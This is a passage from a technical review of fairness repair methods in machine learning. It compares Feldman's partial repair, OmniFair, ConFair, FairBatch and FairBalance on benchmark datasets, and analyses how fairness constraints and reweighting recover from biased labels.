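Del Barrio and colleagues also explain the choice of target. They assume that a small change in a person's features changes the probability of a favourable label only slightly. Full repair then lowers accuracy by at most a constant times the root-mean-square distance that records move. This limit is smallest when the target is an average weighted by group size, so the larger group moves less than it would with Feldman's midpoint.

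### A comparison of the two methods on Adult

Del Barrio and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 people from the Adult dataset, using five numeric features. They repaired only the test data, which covered 2,500 people, so neither model was trained on repaired data. This setup matches the theory for a fixed classifier but differs from how repair is usually used.

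| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| No repair: error / DI | 20.6% / 0.50 | 16.8% / 0.48 |
| Random repair: λ for a DI "at level 0.8" / error | 0.30 / 20.7% | 0.50 / 19.3% |
| Geometric repair: λ for a DI "at level 0.8" / error | 0.55 / 21.4% | 0.50 / 20.8% |
| Full repair, one feature at a time: error / DI | 21.3% / 0.94 | 21.5% / 1.09 |
| Full joint repair, one new record each: error / DI | 21.8% / 0.94 | 22.7% / 1.10 |
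| Full joint repair, several weighted copies each: error / DI | 20.8% / 1.00 | 20.5% / 1.00 |

Elsewhere in the paper, "at level" refers to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for DI. The levels in the second and third rows may therefore leave the estimated DI below 0.8, and a lender that wanted to be confident of reaching 0.8 would have to repair the data more.

With random repair, logistic regression needed a λ of 0.3 and the random forest needed 0.5, although both models started with nearly the same DI. The formula for a fixed classifier suggests why the levels differed. Suppose two models each accept 10% of women and 20% of men before repair. If full repair leads the first to accept 15% of each group and the second to accept 30%, DI reaches 0.8 at λ = 0.67 for the first model and at λ = 0.5 for the second.

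For logistic regression, the error under random repair equals the weighted average. For the random forest, the weighted average is 18.6%, below the 19.3% that del Barrio and colleagues report.

Geometric repair at λ = 0.5 added about four points to the random forest's error, which was most of the increase seen at full repair. For the best possible classifier, the last steps towards parity lose the most accuracy, so the forest's early loss probably comes from the mismatch between training and test data. Training the forest on repaired records might have avoided part of this loss, but it might also have brought back some of the disparity.

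The last three rows show that even λ = 1 can mean different things. When groups differ in size, their members can't be paired one to one, so if each person gets a single new record, the two groups' repaired records don't match exactly and DI only comes close to 1. Del Barrio and colleagues reached exact parity by splitting each person's record into several weighted copies. A lender couldn't apply this directly, because a model may accept some copies of an applicant and reject others.

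### A sweep with little effect

Salvi's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Data Processing on the Algorithm Fairness vs. Accuracy Trade-off*, reports a much flatter curve. Salvi trained a logistic regression on Adult at ten repair levels between 0 and 1, separately for sex and race. For sex, DI improved modestly, with diminishing returns at higher levels, and stayed outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 even at the highest level. Accuracy fell by only about 0.7 percentage points for sex and rose by about 0.5 percentage points for race.

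Salvi's design may explain why repair had so little effect. Salvi describes repairing the training data and then running the test set through the model, but does not mention repairing the test set. If the test set was not repaired, the predictions would be inaccurate, as MathWorks warns people who use its version of the repair method.

| Study | Records repaired | DI on Adult (sex) after full repair | Loss of correctness |
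|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Training and test | Above 0.8 | 2 points of utility |
| Del Barrio and colleagues, logistic regression | Test only | 0.94 | 0.7 points of accuracy |
| Del Barrio and colleagues, random forest | Test only | 1.09 | 4.7 points of accuracy |
| Salvi | Training; test not mentioned | Below 0.8 | 0.7 points of accuracy |

The studies also used different features, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of what each one repaired. But it shows that the same λ can give very different results on the same dataset.

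Salvi ranked the levels by accuracy minus the distance from perfect fairness, and the best level was always 0.5 or lower. The evidence that this is a useful rule is thin. Accuracy changed so little that a 0.01 improvement in DI would have outweighed the whole loss. If DI had kept improving noticeably above λ = 0.5, full repair would have ranked first, so either DI levelled off or the ranking was due to chance. Salvi ran each setting once, had no error bars, and cautions that the results probably don't generalize to other datasets.

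Post-processing had a much larger effect. Salvi combined each repair level with reject option classification, which changes decisions about people close to the cut-off in favour of the unprivileged group. For sex, this brought DI to about 0.90 at every repair level.

### Tuning the model and choosing the level

A badly fitted downstream model can make the effect of λ look erratic. *FairPrep* tested Feldman's repair at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 on German Credit, along with reweighing and two post-processing methods. It trained logistic regressions and decision trees, once with default settings and once after tuning. The tuning compared 12 settings for logistic regression and 72 for the trees, using only the training data. With 16 random splits, the experiment came to 1,344 runs.

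In many cases, tuning made the model more accurate and reduced the variation in fairness between splits. For Feldman's repair, this held for accuracy and DI with both kinds of model. The researchers suggest that the instability in Friedler and colleagues' study may come largely from untuned models. Their test provides less evidence about λ itself, because it covers only two levels and they discuss both levels' results together. It also measures fairness by sex on German Credit, where the recorded sex is unreliable.

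They found a more direct problem in the code for Friedler and colleagues' search over 21 repair levels. The code chose the best setting by its results on the test data. A lender choosing λ doesn't know the outcomes of new applicants, so the reported results at the best levels are too optimistic, most of all on Ricci, which has tiny test sets. Choosing λ on separate validation data and using the test data only once would fix this.

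The scale of the features can also affect accuracy. On Ricci, logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50% when the researchers left the exam scores on their original scale. Decision trees were unaffected. Feldman and colleagues had avoided this problem by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1.

Choosing λ on validation data requires a repair that can be applied to records outside the training data. In *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) note that joint repair is defined only for the records used to calculate it, and that recalculating it for new records is slow. They fit a smooth function to the original repair and apply it to new records, assuming the population hasn't changed. They developed this method for full repair and report satisfactory results on simulated data and German Credit.

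### What λ does to the data

The effect of λ on the data is much smoother than its effect on predictions. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, applied Feldman's repair at three levels to three synthetic datasets, each with one feature. They measured group skew, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them:

| Dataset | DI of the labels | Skew, λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
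|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.72 | 2,356 | 1,268 | 711 | 2.3 |
| D2 | 0.25 | 2,333 | 1,257 | 705 | 3.5 |
| D3 | 1.02 | 2,791 | 1,632 | 959 | 4.7 |

Skew falls fastest at first, because variance depends on the square of the gap between the groups' averages. Halving the gap removes about three quarters of the variation between groups. By this measure, λ = 0.5 removes most of the skew on all three datasets.

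That doesn't make 0.5 a good level for a classifier. In D3 the labels were already at parity, yet the skew was the highest of the three, and repair still removed it. Poe and El Mestari argue that, if the original sample represents the population, full repair leads to inaccurate outcomes because it changes the data most. This is plausible, but they trained no classifier, so their figures don't show how much accuracy is lost at any repair level.

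### Alternatives to a fixed fraction

Some later methods let the engineer limit the remaining difference between groups instead of how far values move. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) defines partial repair by a tolerance for each possible value of the repaired features, where a tolerance of zero means full repair. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) evaluates tolerances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 using DI and F1, and its method doesn't require each person's group. A tolerance is closer to what a lender cares about than λ is, but it still applies to the data, not to the trained model's decisions.

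Even with full repair (λ = 1), the balance between accuracy and fairness can depend on the algorithm used to calculate the target. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several such algorithms, each followed by a logistic regression. Algorithms that work directly with the observed records tended to improve fairness but lose accuracy, while neural-network algorithms tended to keep accuracy but leave some disparity. Two engineers who both report λ = 1 may therefore have made different trade-offs. Many users never vary λ, because AIF360 sets it to 1 by default.

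### What λ alone can achieve

λ can reduce disparity in acceptance rates by a chosen amount only in a special case: random repair of the records given to a fixed classifier. An engineer who wants to cut a gap of 20 points to 5 can then set λ to 0.75 without further tests. In every other case in these experiments, the result at a given λ depended on the data and the model, so a level that worked once is at most a starting point elsewhere.

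Under random repair of a fixed classifier's inputs, removing half of the gap predictably causes half of the accuracy loss of full repair. The best possible classifier can remove the first half with less accuracy loss because, unlike random repair, it changes the closest decisions first.

Mixing in unrepaired records also can't make the model fairer than the better of its two endpoints. In Islam and colleagues' test on Adult, the reductions algorithm was closer to parity than full repair, so no random mixture of decisions from the ordinary model and the fully repaired one could match it. Geometric repair with retraining isn't limited this way, since its DI can overshoot at partial levels, but it isn't guaranteed to do better.

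The engineer also can't use λ to target error rates. In Salvi's sweep for sex, the gap in true positive rates between men and women stayed at about 33 percentage points at every repair level. The repair doesn't use the labels, so it can't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

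## Can repair tuned against the trained model close the gap?

Repair can match constrained training on demographic parity if the engineer tunes it using the trained model's results. The best evidence comes from repairs that change the weights of training records. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tuned such weights and did at least as well as the reductions algorithm in 14 of 16 comparisons. OmniFair and the methods most similar to it all change weights or sampling, so their results don't show whether tuning λ in Feldman's repair would work as well.

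### The search loop

An engineer can tune any repair that has an adjustable setting:

1. Split the records at random into training, validation and test data.
2. Repair the training data at several levels and train a model on each version.
3. Measure each model's accuracy and disparity on the validation data.
4. Try further levels between those that just meet the fairness limit and those that just miss it.
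5. Keep the most accurate model that meets the limit.
6. Measure that model once on the test data.

The third step gives repair the feedback that the reductions algorithm gets after every round, so the engineer can target error rates as well as acceptance rates. With Feldman's repair, the engineer has to place validation and test records using ranks from the training data, just as they would place new applicants.

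Tuning the repair level against the trained model requires more training. A grid of 21 repair levels with 12 settings of the downstream model takes 252 runs. If disparity always moves in one direction as λ rises, bisection can locate the right level to within 0.01 in nine runs, two for the endpoints and seven to halve the interval. But Feldman's repair doesn't guarantee this, since DI can jump or overshoot at partial levels, so a grid is safer. The engineer also has to repeat the search for every new downstream model.

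### OmniFair: one setting for all the weights

OmniFair has a single setting, called k here because its developers' symbol, λ, already stands for the repair level. For demographic parity, the weights depend on k and on each group's share of the training data, p₁ for the privileged group and p₀ for the unprivileged group:

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a favourable label | 1 − k/p₁ | 1 + k/p₀ |
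| Weight of an unfavourable label | 1 + k/p₁ | 1 − k/p₀ |

With a 70:30 split and k = 0.06, the privileged weights are 0.914 and 1.086, and the unprivileged weights are 1.2 and 0.8. These are exactly twice the weights in the sampling method of Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, and doubling every weight doesn't change which classifier is best. So for a flexible model that uses S, OmniFair's weights also produce the best cut-offs.

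The search for k starts with an ordinary model (k = 0) and stops there if that model meets the limit. Otherwise it tries k = 1 and keeps doubling k until the gap closes enough or reverses. It then repeatedly halves the interval until the interval is narrower than 0.0001. If k = 1 is large enough, the whole search trains 16 models.

Bisection works because raising k can't widen the gap again before it has closed. Let A be the accuracy on the training data and D the unprivileged group's acceptance rate minus the privileged group's. The weights make the learner maximize A + k · D. Suppose classifier 1 is best at k₁ and classifier 2 is best at a larger value, k₂. Then:

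A₁ + k₁ · D₁ ≥ A₂ + k₁ · D₂

A₂ + k₂ · D₂ ≥ A₁ + k₂ · D₁

Adding the two lines gives (k₂ − k₁) · (D₂ − D₁) ≥ 0, so D₂ is at least as large as D₁. The first line then implies A₂ is no larger than A₁. The smallest k that meets the limit is therefore the most accurate choice. This proof assumes the learner finds the best classifier on the training data. Real learners minimize a smoother loss, and OmniFair checks the limit on validation data, so the rule is only approximate in practice.

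Zhang, Chu and colleagues classify OmniFair as constrained training because it needs the learning algorithm to find the weights. But OmniFair doesn't change that algorithm, and an engineer could save the final weights with the dataset like those of any other repair.

### How OmniFair compared with constrained training

The researchers tested OmniFair on Adult, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset and records of law graduates who took the bar exam. They averaged results over ten random splits and tuned the fairness settings and the ordinary model settings on validation data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a logistic regression lost when the demographic parity difference was limited to 0.03. A dash means no setting met the limit.

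| Dataset | OmniFair | Reweighing | Calmon's repair | Zafar's constraint | Reductions algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Adult | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Bar exam | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bank marketing | 0.1 | −0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |

They also trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which Zafar's constraint can't handle. Across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, OmniFair lost less accuracy than the reductions algorithm in 11, the same amount in three and slightly more in two. The largest difference was for random forests on the bar exam data, where OmniFair lost 0.3 points and the reductions algorithm lost 5.8. Most of the other differences were under one point, and the table of results has no error bars. The test is therefore stronger evidence that tuned weights match constrained training than that they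 beat it.

This comparison is better controlled than most because all the methods in the table aim at demographic parity and had to meet the same disparity limit with the same kind of model. Its main weakness is that OmniFair's developers ran it. Tuning seems to have helped, since OmniFair lost less accuracy than fixed reweighing in 14 of the 16 cases. Reweighing has no setting to tune, so it may have removed more disparity than the limit required.

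On Adult, OmniFair was about ten times as fast as the reductions algorithm. A complete search with logistic regression took 29 seconds, or 16 seconds when each new model started from the previous one's parameters.

An engineer can impose several limits at once by giving each its own k. OmniFair repeatedly adjusts the k for the most violated limit until all the limits hold or it stops without a solution. On COMPAS, Zhang, Chu and colleagues limited the gaps in both acceptance rates and false negative rates. No setting kept both gaps within 0.02 on the validation data. With a limit of 0.03, accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.6%, but the gap in false negative rates on the test data was 0.044.

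### ConFair: extra weight for typical records

Yang and Meliou (2023), in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*, argue that raising the weight of every record in a group also amplifies outliers and errors. Their method, ConFair, starts with Kamiran and Calders's weights and adds more weight only to typical records. A record counts as typical if combinations of its numeric features fall within limits fitted to the densest part of the data for its group and label.

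A setting α controls the extra weight. In the loan example with 200 applicants, a qualified applicant from the unprivileged group has a weight of 1.5 under ordinary reweighing. With α = 0.5, the weight rises to 2.0 for a typical applicant and stays at 1.5 for an unusual one. Typical unqualified applicants from the privileged group get half the increase, from 1.17 to 1.42. ConFair searches for the α that brings DI closest to 1 on validation data.

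Yang and Meliou tested ConFair on seven datasets with logistic regression and boosted trees, averaging over 20 random splits. On most datasets, it brought DI at least as close to 1 as fixed reweighing did, without a notable loss of balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates). But the search can be sensitive to small differences in α. When boosted trees predicted health insurance, it returned an α of 0.028, although 0.030 would have been best, and ConFair did worse than fixed reweighing. The only method in the study that might count as constrained training is OmniFair. The results therefore support tuning a repair, but provide little evidence about whether tuning closes the gap with constrained training.

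OmniFair did badly in the same study. On the bar exam data and one census task, the logistic regression gave everyone the same prediction. On two other datasets, training the boosted trees produced no model. These results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy loss of only 0.3 points that OmniFair's developers reported for the bar exam. A possible explanation is that most people in the bar exam data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone then gives full parity and high accuracy, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. A search that maximizes accuracy could select such a model, and the small loss of accuracy would not reveal the problem. An engineer can guard against this by also requiring a minimum balanced accuracy.

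Yang and Meliou also found that disparity changed erratically as they varied OmniFair's setting, and much more steadily as they varied α. They attribute the erratic changes to the extra weight that OmniFair gives to noisy records. OmniFair's proof doesn't rule out such changes, because it covers only learners that find the best classifier on the training data.

They then tuned the weights with one kind of model and used them to train another. ConFair performed worse than before but still improved fairness on most datasets. OmniFair sometimes brought no improvement or produced a model that predicted only one class. Tuned weights are therefore partly specific to the model used to tune them, so an organization that publishes a repaired dataset for others can't rely on its own tuning.

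### FairBatch: adjusting the sample during training

*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) avoids repeated training by adjusting the data within a single run. Many models learn from small random batches of records and go through the whole dataset many times. After each full pass, called an epoch, FairBatch measures the disparity and changes how often each kind of record appears in the next batches.

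Suppose the goal is equal true positive rates, and 10% of the training records are unprivileged people with favourable labels while 20% are privileged people with favourable labels. If the model misses the unprivileged ones more often, FairBatch might raise their share of the next batches to 10.5% and lower the privileged share to 19.5%, leaving the other 70% unchanged. Under fairly mild conditions, the gap has a single lowest point as these shares vary, and repeating such steps is guaranteed to bring the shares within one step of it. For demographic parity, FairBatch adjusts the mix of labels within each group, which requires two settings, and the guarantee no longer applies.

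FairBatch changes only the sampling, like a repair, but does so during training, like a constrained method. The table compares it with a fixed repair and a constrained method, using logistic regression and sex as the sensitive attribute. Each pair of numbers is accuracy followed by disparity, the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

| Method | COMPAS, true positive rates | COMPAS, acceptance rates | Adult, acceptance rates |
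|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.681 / 0.239 | 0.681 / 0.192 | 0.845 / 0.125 |
| Reweighing | 0.685 / 0.137 | 0.685 / 0.103 | 0.835 / 0.052 |
| Adversarial training | 0.683 / 0.067 | 0.683 / 0.054 | 0.815 / 0.018 |
| FairBatch | 0.681 / 0.022 | 0.681 / 0.036 | 0.823 / 0.010 |

On Adult, FairBatch beat adversarial training on both measures. On COMPAS, it left less disparity at almost the same accuracy, although the difference in acceptance-rate disparity is within the variation between runs. On a synthetic dataset with demographic parity as the goal, FairBatch was closer to parity but about two points less accurate, so neither was better. Roh and colleagues removed one term from the adversarial method to make training more stable, and they didn't test the reductions algorithm. So FairBatch matched one constrained method, which may not be the strongest.

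Fixed reweighing can also worsen a fairness measure it does not target. On the Adult dataset, it raised the disparity in true positive rates from 0.054 to 0.134. FairBatch, which targets that disparity directly, reduced it to 0.011.

The same experiments included label bias correction, a repair that trains a complete model, updates the weights from its results and starts again. It came very close to FairBatch's disparity on Adult for both measures, so full retraining can provide the necessary feedback. But it can be slow. On the synthetic data, label bias correction needed 16,000 epochs to reach a disparity of 0.042, while FairBatch reached 0.040 in 450.

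### FairBalance: aiming at equalized odds without a search

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, try to reach equalized odds with weights that need no tuning. Each person's weight is the size of their group divided by the number of people in that group who share their label. In the loan example, qualified applicants get a weight of 2.5 in the privileged group and 5 in the unprivileged group. Unqualified applicants get 1.67 and 1.25. Each label then has a total weight of 100 in each group.

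The idea relies on a property of logistic regression. If the model can adjust to each group separately, its weighted average score in a group equals the weighted share of favourable labels there, which is now one half. So in every group, the average scores of people with favourable labels and of people with unfavourable labels add up to 1.

But equal sums don't ensure equal error rates. One group's average scores for the two labels could be 0.8 and 0.2, and another's 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs sum to 1, but the model separates the labels much better in the first group. The weights make the two gaps in equalized odds cancel out without removing either. They also work on average scores, which can differ from decisions.

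Yu and colleagues tested logistic regression on eight datasets, four of which had two sensitive attributes. The table shows median accuracy over 30 splits, followed by the largest gap in true positive rates between any two groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.85 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.17 | 0.81 / 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.66 / 0.07 |
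| Credit card default | 0.81 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.69 / 0.17 |

FairBalance worked well on COMPAS. On Adult, it more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by four points. On the credit card data, it made the model both much less accurate and less fair. The measure based on average scores still improved, from 0.08 to 0.01, so an engineer who checked only the scores would have missed the failure. Balancing the labels probably caused the failure. Most cardholders don't default, so giving defaulters the same total weight as non-defaulters makes the model reject many more people.

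A check on validation data would reveal the problem, but FairBalance has no setting to correct it. The study compares FairBalance only with other repairs, so it doesn't show that repair can match constrained training on equalized odds.

### Searching repair and model settings together

The best settings for the downstream model can change with the repair, so it makes sense to tune both together. In a grid search, each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of training runs. Bayesian optimization usually needs fewer runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the accuracy and disparity of untried settings, and trains a model with the most promising settings next. A multi-objective search estimates the whole fairness-accuracy frontier, so the engineer doesn't have to set a fairness limit in advance.

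OmniFair, ConFair and FairBatch all use simpler searches, so their results don't show how much these techniques would add. The techniques would help constrained training too, since it has model settings and a slack to tune.

### Repair for models that need no training

Tabular foundation models could greatly reduce the computation needed for repeated repair. These models, such as TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT, are large neural networks pretrained on many datasets. A user supplies labelled records as context, and the model predicts the labels of new records without further training. To test another repair level, an engineer only has to change the context and run the predictions again.

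Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three repairs on eight datasets. One of them, Fairlearn's correlation remover, was applied at full strength to both the context and the new records, and it often made predictions less fair. On census income data with TabPFN, the demographic parity difference rose from 0.14 to 0.26.

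This happened because the repair revealed S. On these data, TabPFN could predict S from the other features with 77% accuracy before the repair and 100% after it. The correlation remover shifts each group's values by a different amount, and a strong model can detect the shift. For example, if the repair adds 0.3 to women's ages and subtracts 0.4 from men's, an age of 40 becomes 40.3 for a woman and 39.6 for a man, so the decimal identifies the group.

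When the researchers repaired only the context and left new records unchanged, the accuracy of predicting S fell to 54%, and the predictions became fairer than without repair. They recommend this version for tabular foundation models, whereas the usual advice for Feldman's repair is to transform new records too. Leaving new records unchanged also avoids using S when making a decision.

Kenfack and colleagues' most successful repair selects which records to include in the context. A separate model predicts which groups each person could plausibly belong to, and only people for whom both groups are plausible go into the context. The context therefore contains few examples that connect S with the label. On Adult, this reduced the demographic parity difference from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points and accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. Part of the lost accuracy comes from the smaller context. When they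 varied the setting that controls how strict the selection is, the trade-off changed more steadily than with the correlation remover.

Including equal numbers from each group helped very little. That fits the theory, since equal group sizes don't change the share of favourable labels within each group. Current tabular foundation models can't use weights, so an engineer can't apply OmniFair or reweighing directly, but could get a similar effect by sampling the context by group and label together. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban sample this way for ordinary models, but the study didn't test it.

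Constrained training is harder to apply here because the user doesn't train the model. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies it during pretraining. Its model, FairTFM, is trained on synthetic datasets in which a randomly chosen feature serves as S, while an adversary is trained to predict that feature from the model's internal representation. The user then marks the real sensitive attribute in the context. In the main evaluation, on 120 census tasks, disparity was 32–75% lower and accuracy 2–11% lower than for the strongest ordinary foundation model.

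The balance between accuracy and fairness is fixed during that advance training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues trained a separate version of FairTFM for each of four adversary strengths. A lender that wanted a different balance would need another version, but it could adjust a repair of the context in a few prediction runs. Repair is therefore easier to control than constrained training for these models, though the opposite is usually true.

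### How precisely can a search hit its target?

Cheap searches don't produce more people to measure fairness on. Suppose the validation data contain 300 people from each group, and the model accepts about 20% of both. The 95% margin of error for the measured gap in acceptance rates is:

1.96 · √(2 · 0.2 · 0.8 / 300) = 0.064

A model with a measured gap of zero could easily have a true gap of 6 points in either direction. In terms of DI, a measured value of 1 is compatible with a true value of about 0.73, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. The margin shrinks slowly as the groups grow:

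| People per group | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 points |
| 1,400 | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 12,300 | 1.0 point |

The margins for true positive rates are wider. If 20% of each group of 300 have a favourable label, each rate depends on 60 people, and the margin is 17.5 points for rates near 60%. OmniFair tunes k to within 0.0001, which is far more precise than a small validation set can justify.

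The engineer may also pick a model whose gap is small in the validation data only by chance. This happened in OmniFair's experiments on COMPAS. With a limit of 0.03 and a small validation set, the disparity on test data was above the limit, and it settled near 0.03 only as the validation set grew. Even with a large validation set, a model chosen because it just meets the limit has roughly an even chance of exceeding it in the wider population.

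A lender can allow for this by searching under a stricter limit than it needs. With 5,000 people per group and acceptance rates near 20%, a measured gap of at most 1.7 points gives about 95% confidence that the true gap is below 3 points. The confidence is somewhat lower if the lender picked the model from many candidates, so the lender needs the final check on fresh data. If the model fails that check, the lender needs new test data before trying again.

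## Does lost accuracy mean the same thing when the labels are biased?

Lost accuracy means something different when the labels are biased, because accuracy measures agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels understate one group's merit, a fairer classifier can score worse while making better decisions. Engineers can rarely tell how much this affects a given dataset, because few datasets include a more reliable label to check against.

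Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 40 in each group are qualified. But the records list 10 of the 40 qualified people in the unprivileged group as unqualified.

| Decision rule | Accepted (privileged / unprivileged) | DI | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the records | 40 / 30 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Accept everyone who is qualified | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
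| Follow the records and add 10 unqualified people | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On a benchmark, the second rule would have 10 errors, and parity would appear to lower accuracy by five points when it really raised it by five. The third rule has the same DI and measured accuracy but is worse than following the records, so parity corrects for biased labels only if the classifier accepts the right people.

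### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness method produces the best classifier even though the engineer has only biased records. They assume that the privileged group's records are accurate and that two things go wrong with the unprivileged group's:

- Some records are missing. A favourable record stays in the data with probability β₊ and an unfavourable one with probability β₋.
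- Some labels are wrong. Each remaining favourable label changes to unfavourable with probability ν.

They also assume unlimited data and equal base rates. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and misclassifies a share η of each, with its errors spread at random.

Take 100 unprivileged applicants, of whom the best classifier accepts 50, and let η be 20%. No records are missing, but half of the favourable labels are wrong:

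| | Truly favourable | Truly unfavourable | Recorded as favourable | Recorded as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier accepts | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Best classifier rejects | 10 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Unfavourable labels are now the majority in both rows, so ordinary training would reject the whole group. Blum and Stangl's remedy is equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates. The best classifier still meets this constraint on the biased records. It accepts 20 of the 25 unprivileged people with a favourable label, or 80%, the same rate as in the privileged group, because the random label changes remove the same proportion of favourable labels from each row.

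Rejecting the whole unprivileged group would give it a true positive rate of zero, and the constraint would then require a rate of zero for the privileged group too. With 100 people in each group, rejecting everyone makes 75 errors on the recorded labels, while the best classifier makes 55.

In general, the best classifier wins if two conditions hold, where r is the unprivileged group's share of the population:

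(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η) · β₊ · (1 − 2ν) − η · β₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η) · β₋ − η · β₊ · (1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that it beats rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it beats accepting everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of this bias if the unprivileged group is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%.

Full equalized odds works when records are missing but not when labels are wrong. In the example, the best classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 40% in the unprivileged group (30 of 75) and 20% in the privileged group (10 of 50), so the constraint rules it out.

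Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate for both kinds of bias. They are right about missing records but seem mistaken about wrong labels. Changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier in the example still accepts 50 of 100 people in each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives separate conditions for demographic parity, which reduce to the two conditions above when no records are missing.

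### When reweighting does the same

Blum and Stangl compare these constraints with a repair that multiplies the weight of the unprivileged group's favourable records until the weighted share of favourable labels matches the privileged group's. In the example, the multiplier is 3. The top row then has a weight of 60 for favourable labels and 30 for unfavourable ones, and the bottom row has 15 and 45. Ordinary training on the weighted data correctly accepts the people in the top row and rejects those in the bottom row. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which adjusts both groups, gives the same decisions here.

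The repair fails when the two kinds of bias cancel out in the share of favourable labels. Suppose 30 of 120 unprivileged people are qualified, which is 25%, the same share as in the privileged group. Two thirds of the unqualified people's records are missing, which leaves 30, and half of the qualified people have the wrong label. The data now contain 60 people, of whom 15 have a favourable label. That is again 25%, so the repair changes nothing. But half of the qualified people's labels are still wrong, and with slightly more bias, ordinary training would reject all the qualified people. An equal-opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier.

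The table shows which methods can recover the best classifier in this model, if the groups' sizes and the error rates allow it:

| Method | Missing records | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized-odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity constraint | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting to equal label rates | Yes | Yes | No |

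Constrained training directly outperforms the repair here, but this repair runs once and uses only label rates. An engineer who tuned the weights against a trained model's true positive rates would notice the failure. In the last example, the model would accept none of the unprivileged people with a favourable label, and slightly increasing those people's weight would fix it.

### How far recovery extends

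Sharma and Deshpande showed that this kind of bias changes people's probabilities of a favourable label but not their ranking within a group. If a quarter of the labels that should be favourable are recorded as unfavourable, and no records are missing, a true probability of 0.60 appears as 0.45. The right cut-off for that group is then 0.375 on the recorded probabilities, which is equivalent to 0.5 on the true ones. In Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's formula, lowering the cut-off for the unprivileged group reduces accuracy, but when the labels are biased, it may correct for errors in the labels.

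But a fairness constraint doesn't find that exact cut-off. Recovery works in Blum and Stangl's model because nobody is borderline. Everyone in the first example has a true probability of 0.8 or 0.2, so any cut-off in between gives the same decisions. Sharma and Deshpande relaxed this assumption by letting the uncertainty vary between people, as long as it stays below a limit under 50%.

For arbitrary data, they prove recovery only for people whose true probability is far enough from 0.5, and only if the best decisions about those people already satisfy equal opportunity. A further result covers any family of models, but it requires that small changes to the probabilities, of size ε, leave the best classifier the same, and that favourable and unfavourable records go missing at nearly the same rate. Their formula allows up to a quarter of the unprivileged group's favourable labels to be wrong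 when ε = 0.05, no records are missing and the group makes up 20% of the population.

### Simulated bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested real learning algorithms on data for which they had both biased and unbiased labels. They generated some datasets with labels independent of S, then biased the labels. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded labels as unbiased and added bias to a copy. They trained on the biased labels and measured F1 against both the biased and the unbiased labels.

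Fairness sometimes lowered F1 when the classifiers were scored against the biased labels, but the fairer classifiers did better than ordinary training when scored against the unbiased labels, and their lead grew with the amount of bias. This held for reweighing and for a constrained method that penalizes unequal acceptance rates. The result depended on equal base rates, which the researchers created in COMPAS by dropping some records. On COMPAS with its real base rates, fairness reduced F1 even against the unbiased labels when little bias had been added, and helped only once the added bias was large.

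When favourable records of the unprivileged group were missing from the training data, both methods overcorrected and treated the privileged group unfairly. Their F1 scores fell against both sets of labels. A third method stayed close to parity because it measured acceptance rates on separate, unlabelled data representative of the population. According to NeurIPS's published decision on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers valued the paper's ideas but found its experiments lacking.

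In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain the overcorrection. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each group are qualified, but half of the qualified unprivileged people are missing from the data. The right classifier accepts 20 of the remaining 80, or 25%. Matching the privileged group's 40% means accepting 32, including 12 unqualified people. In the full population, this classifier would accept 52% of the unprivileged group.

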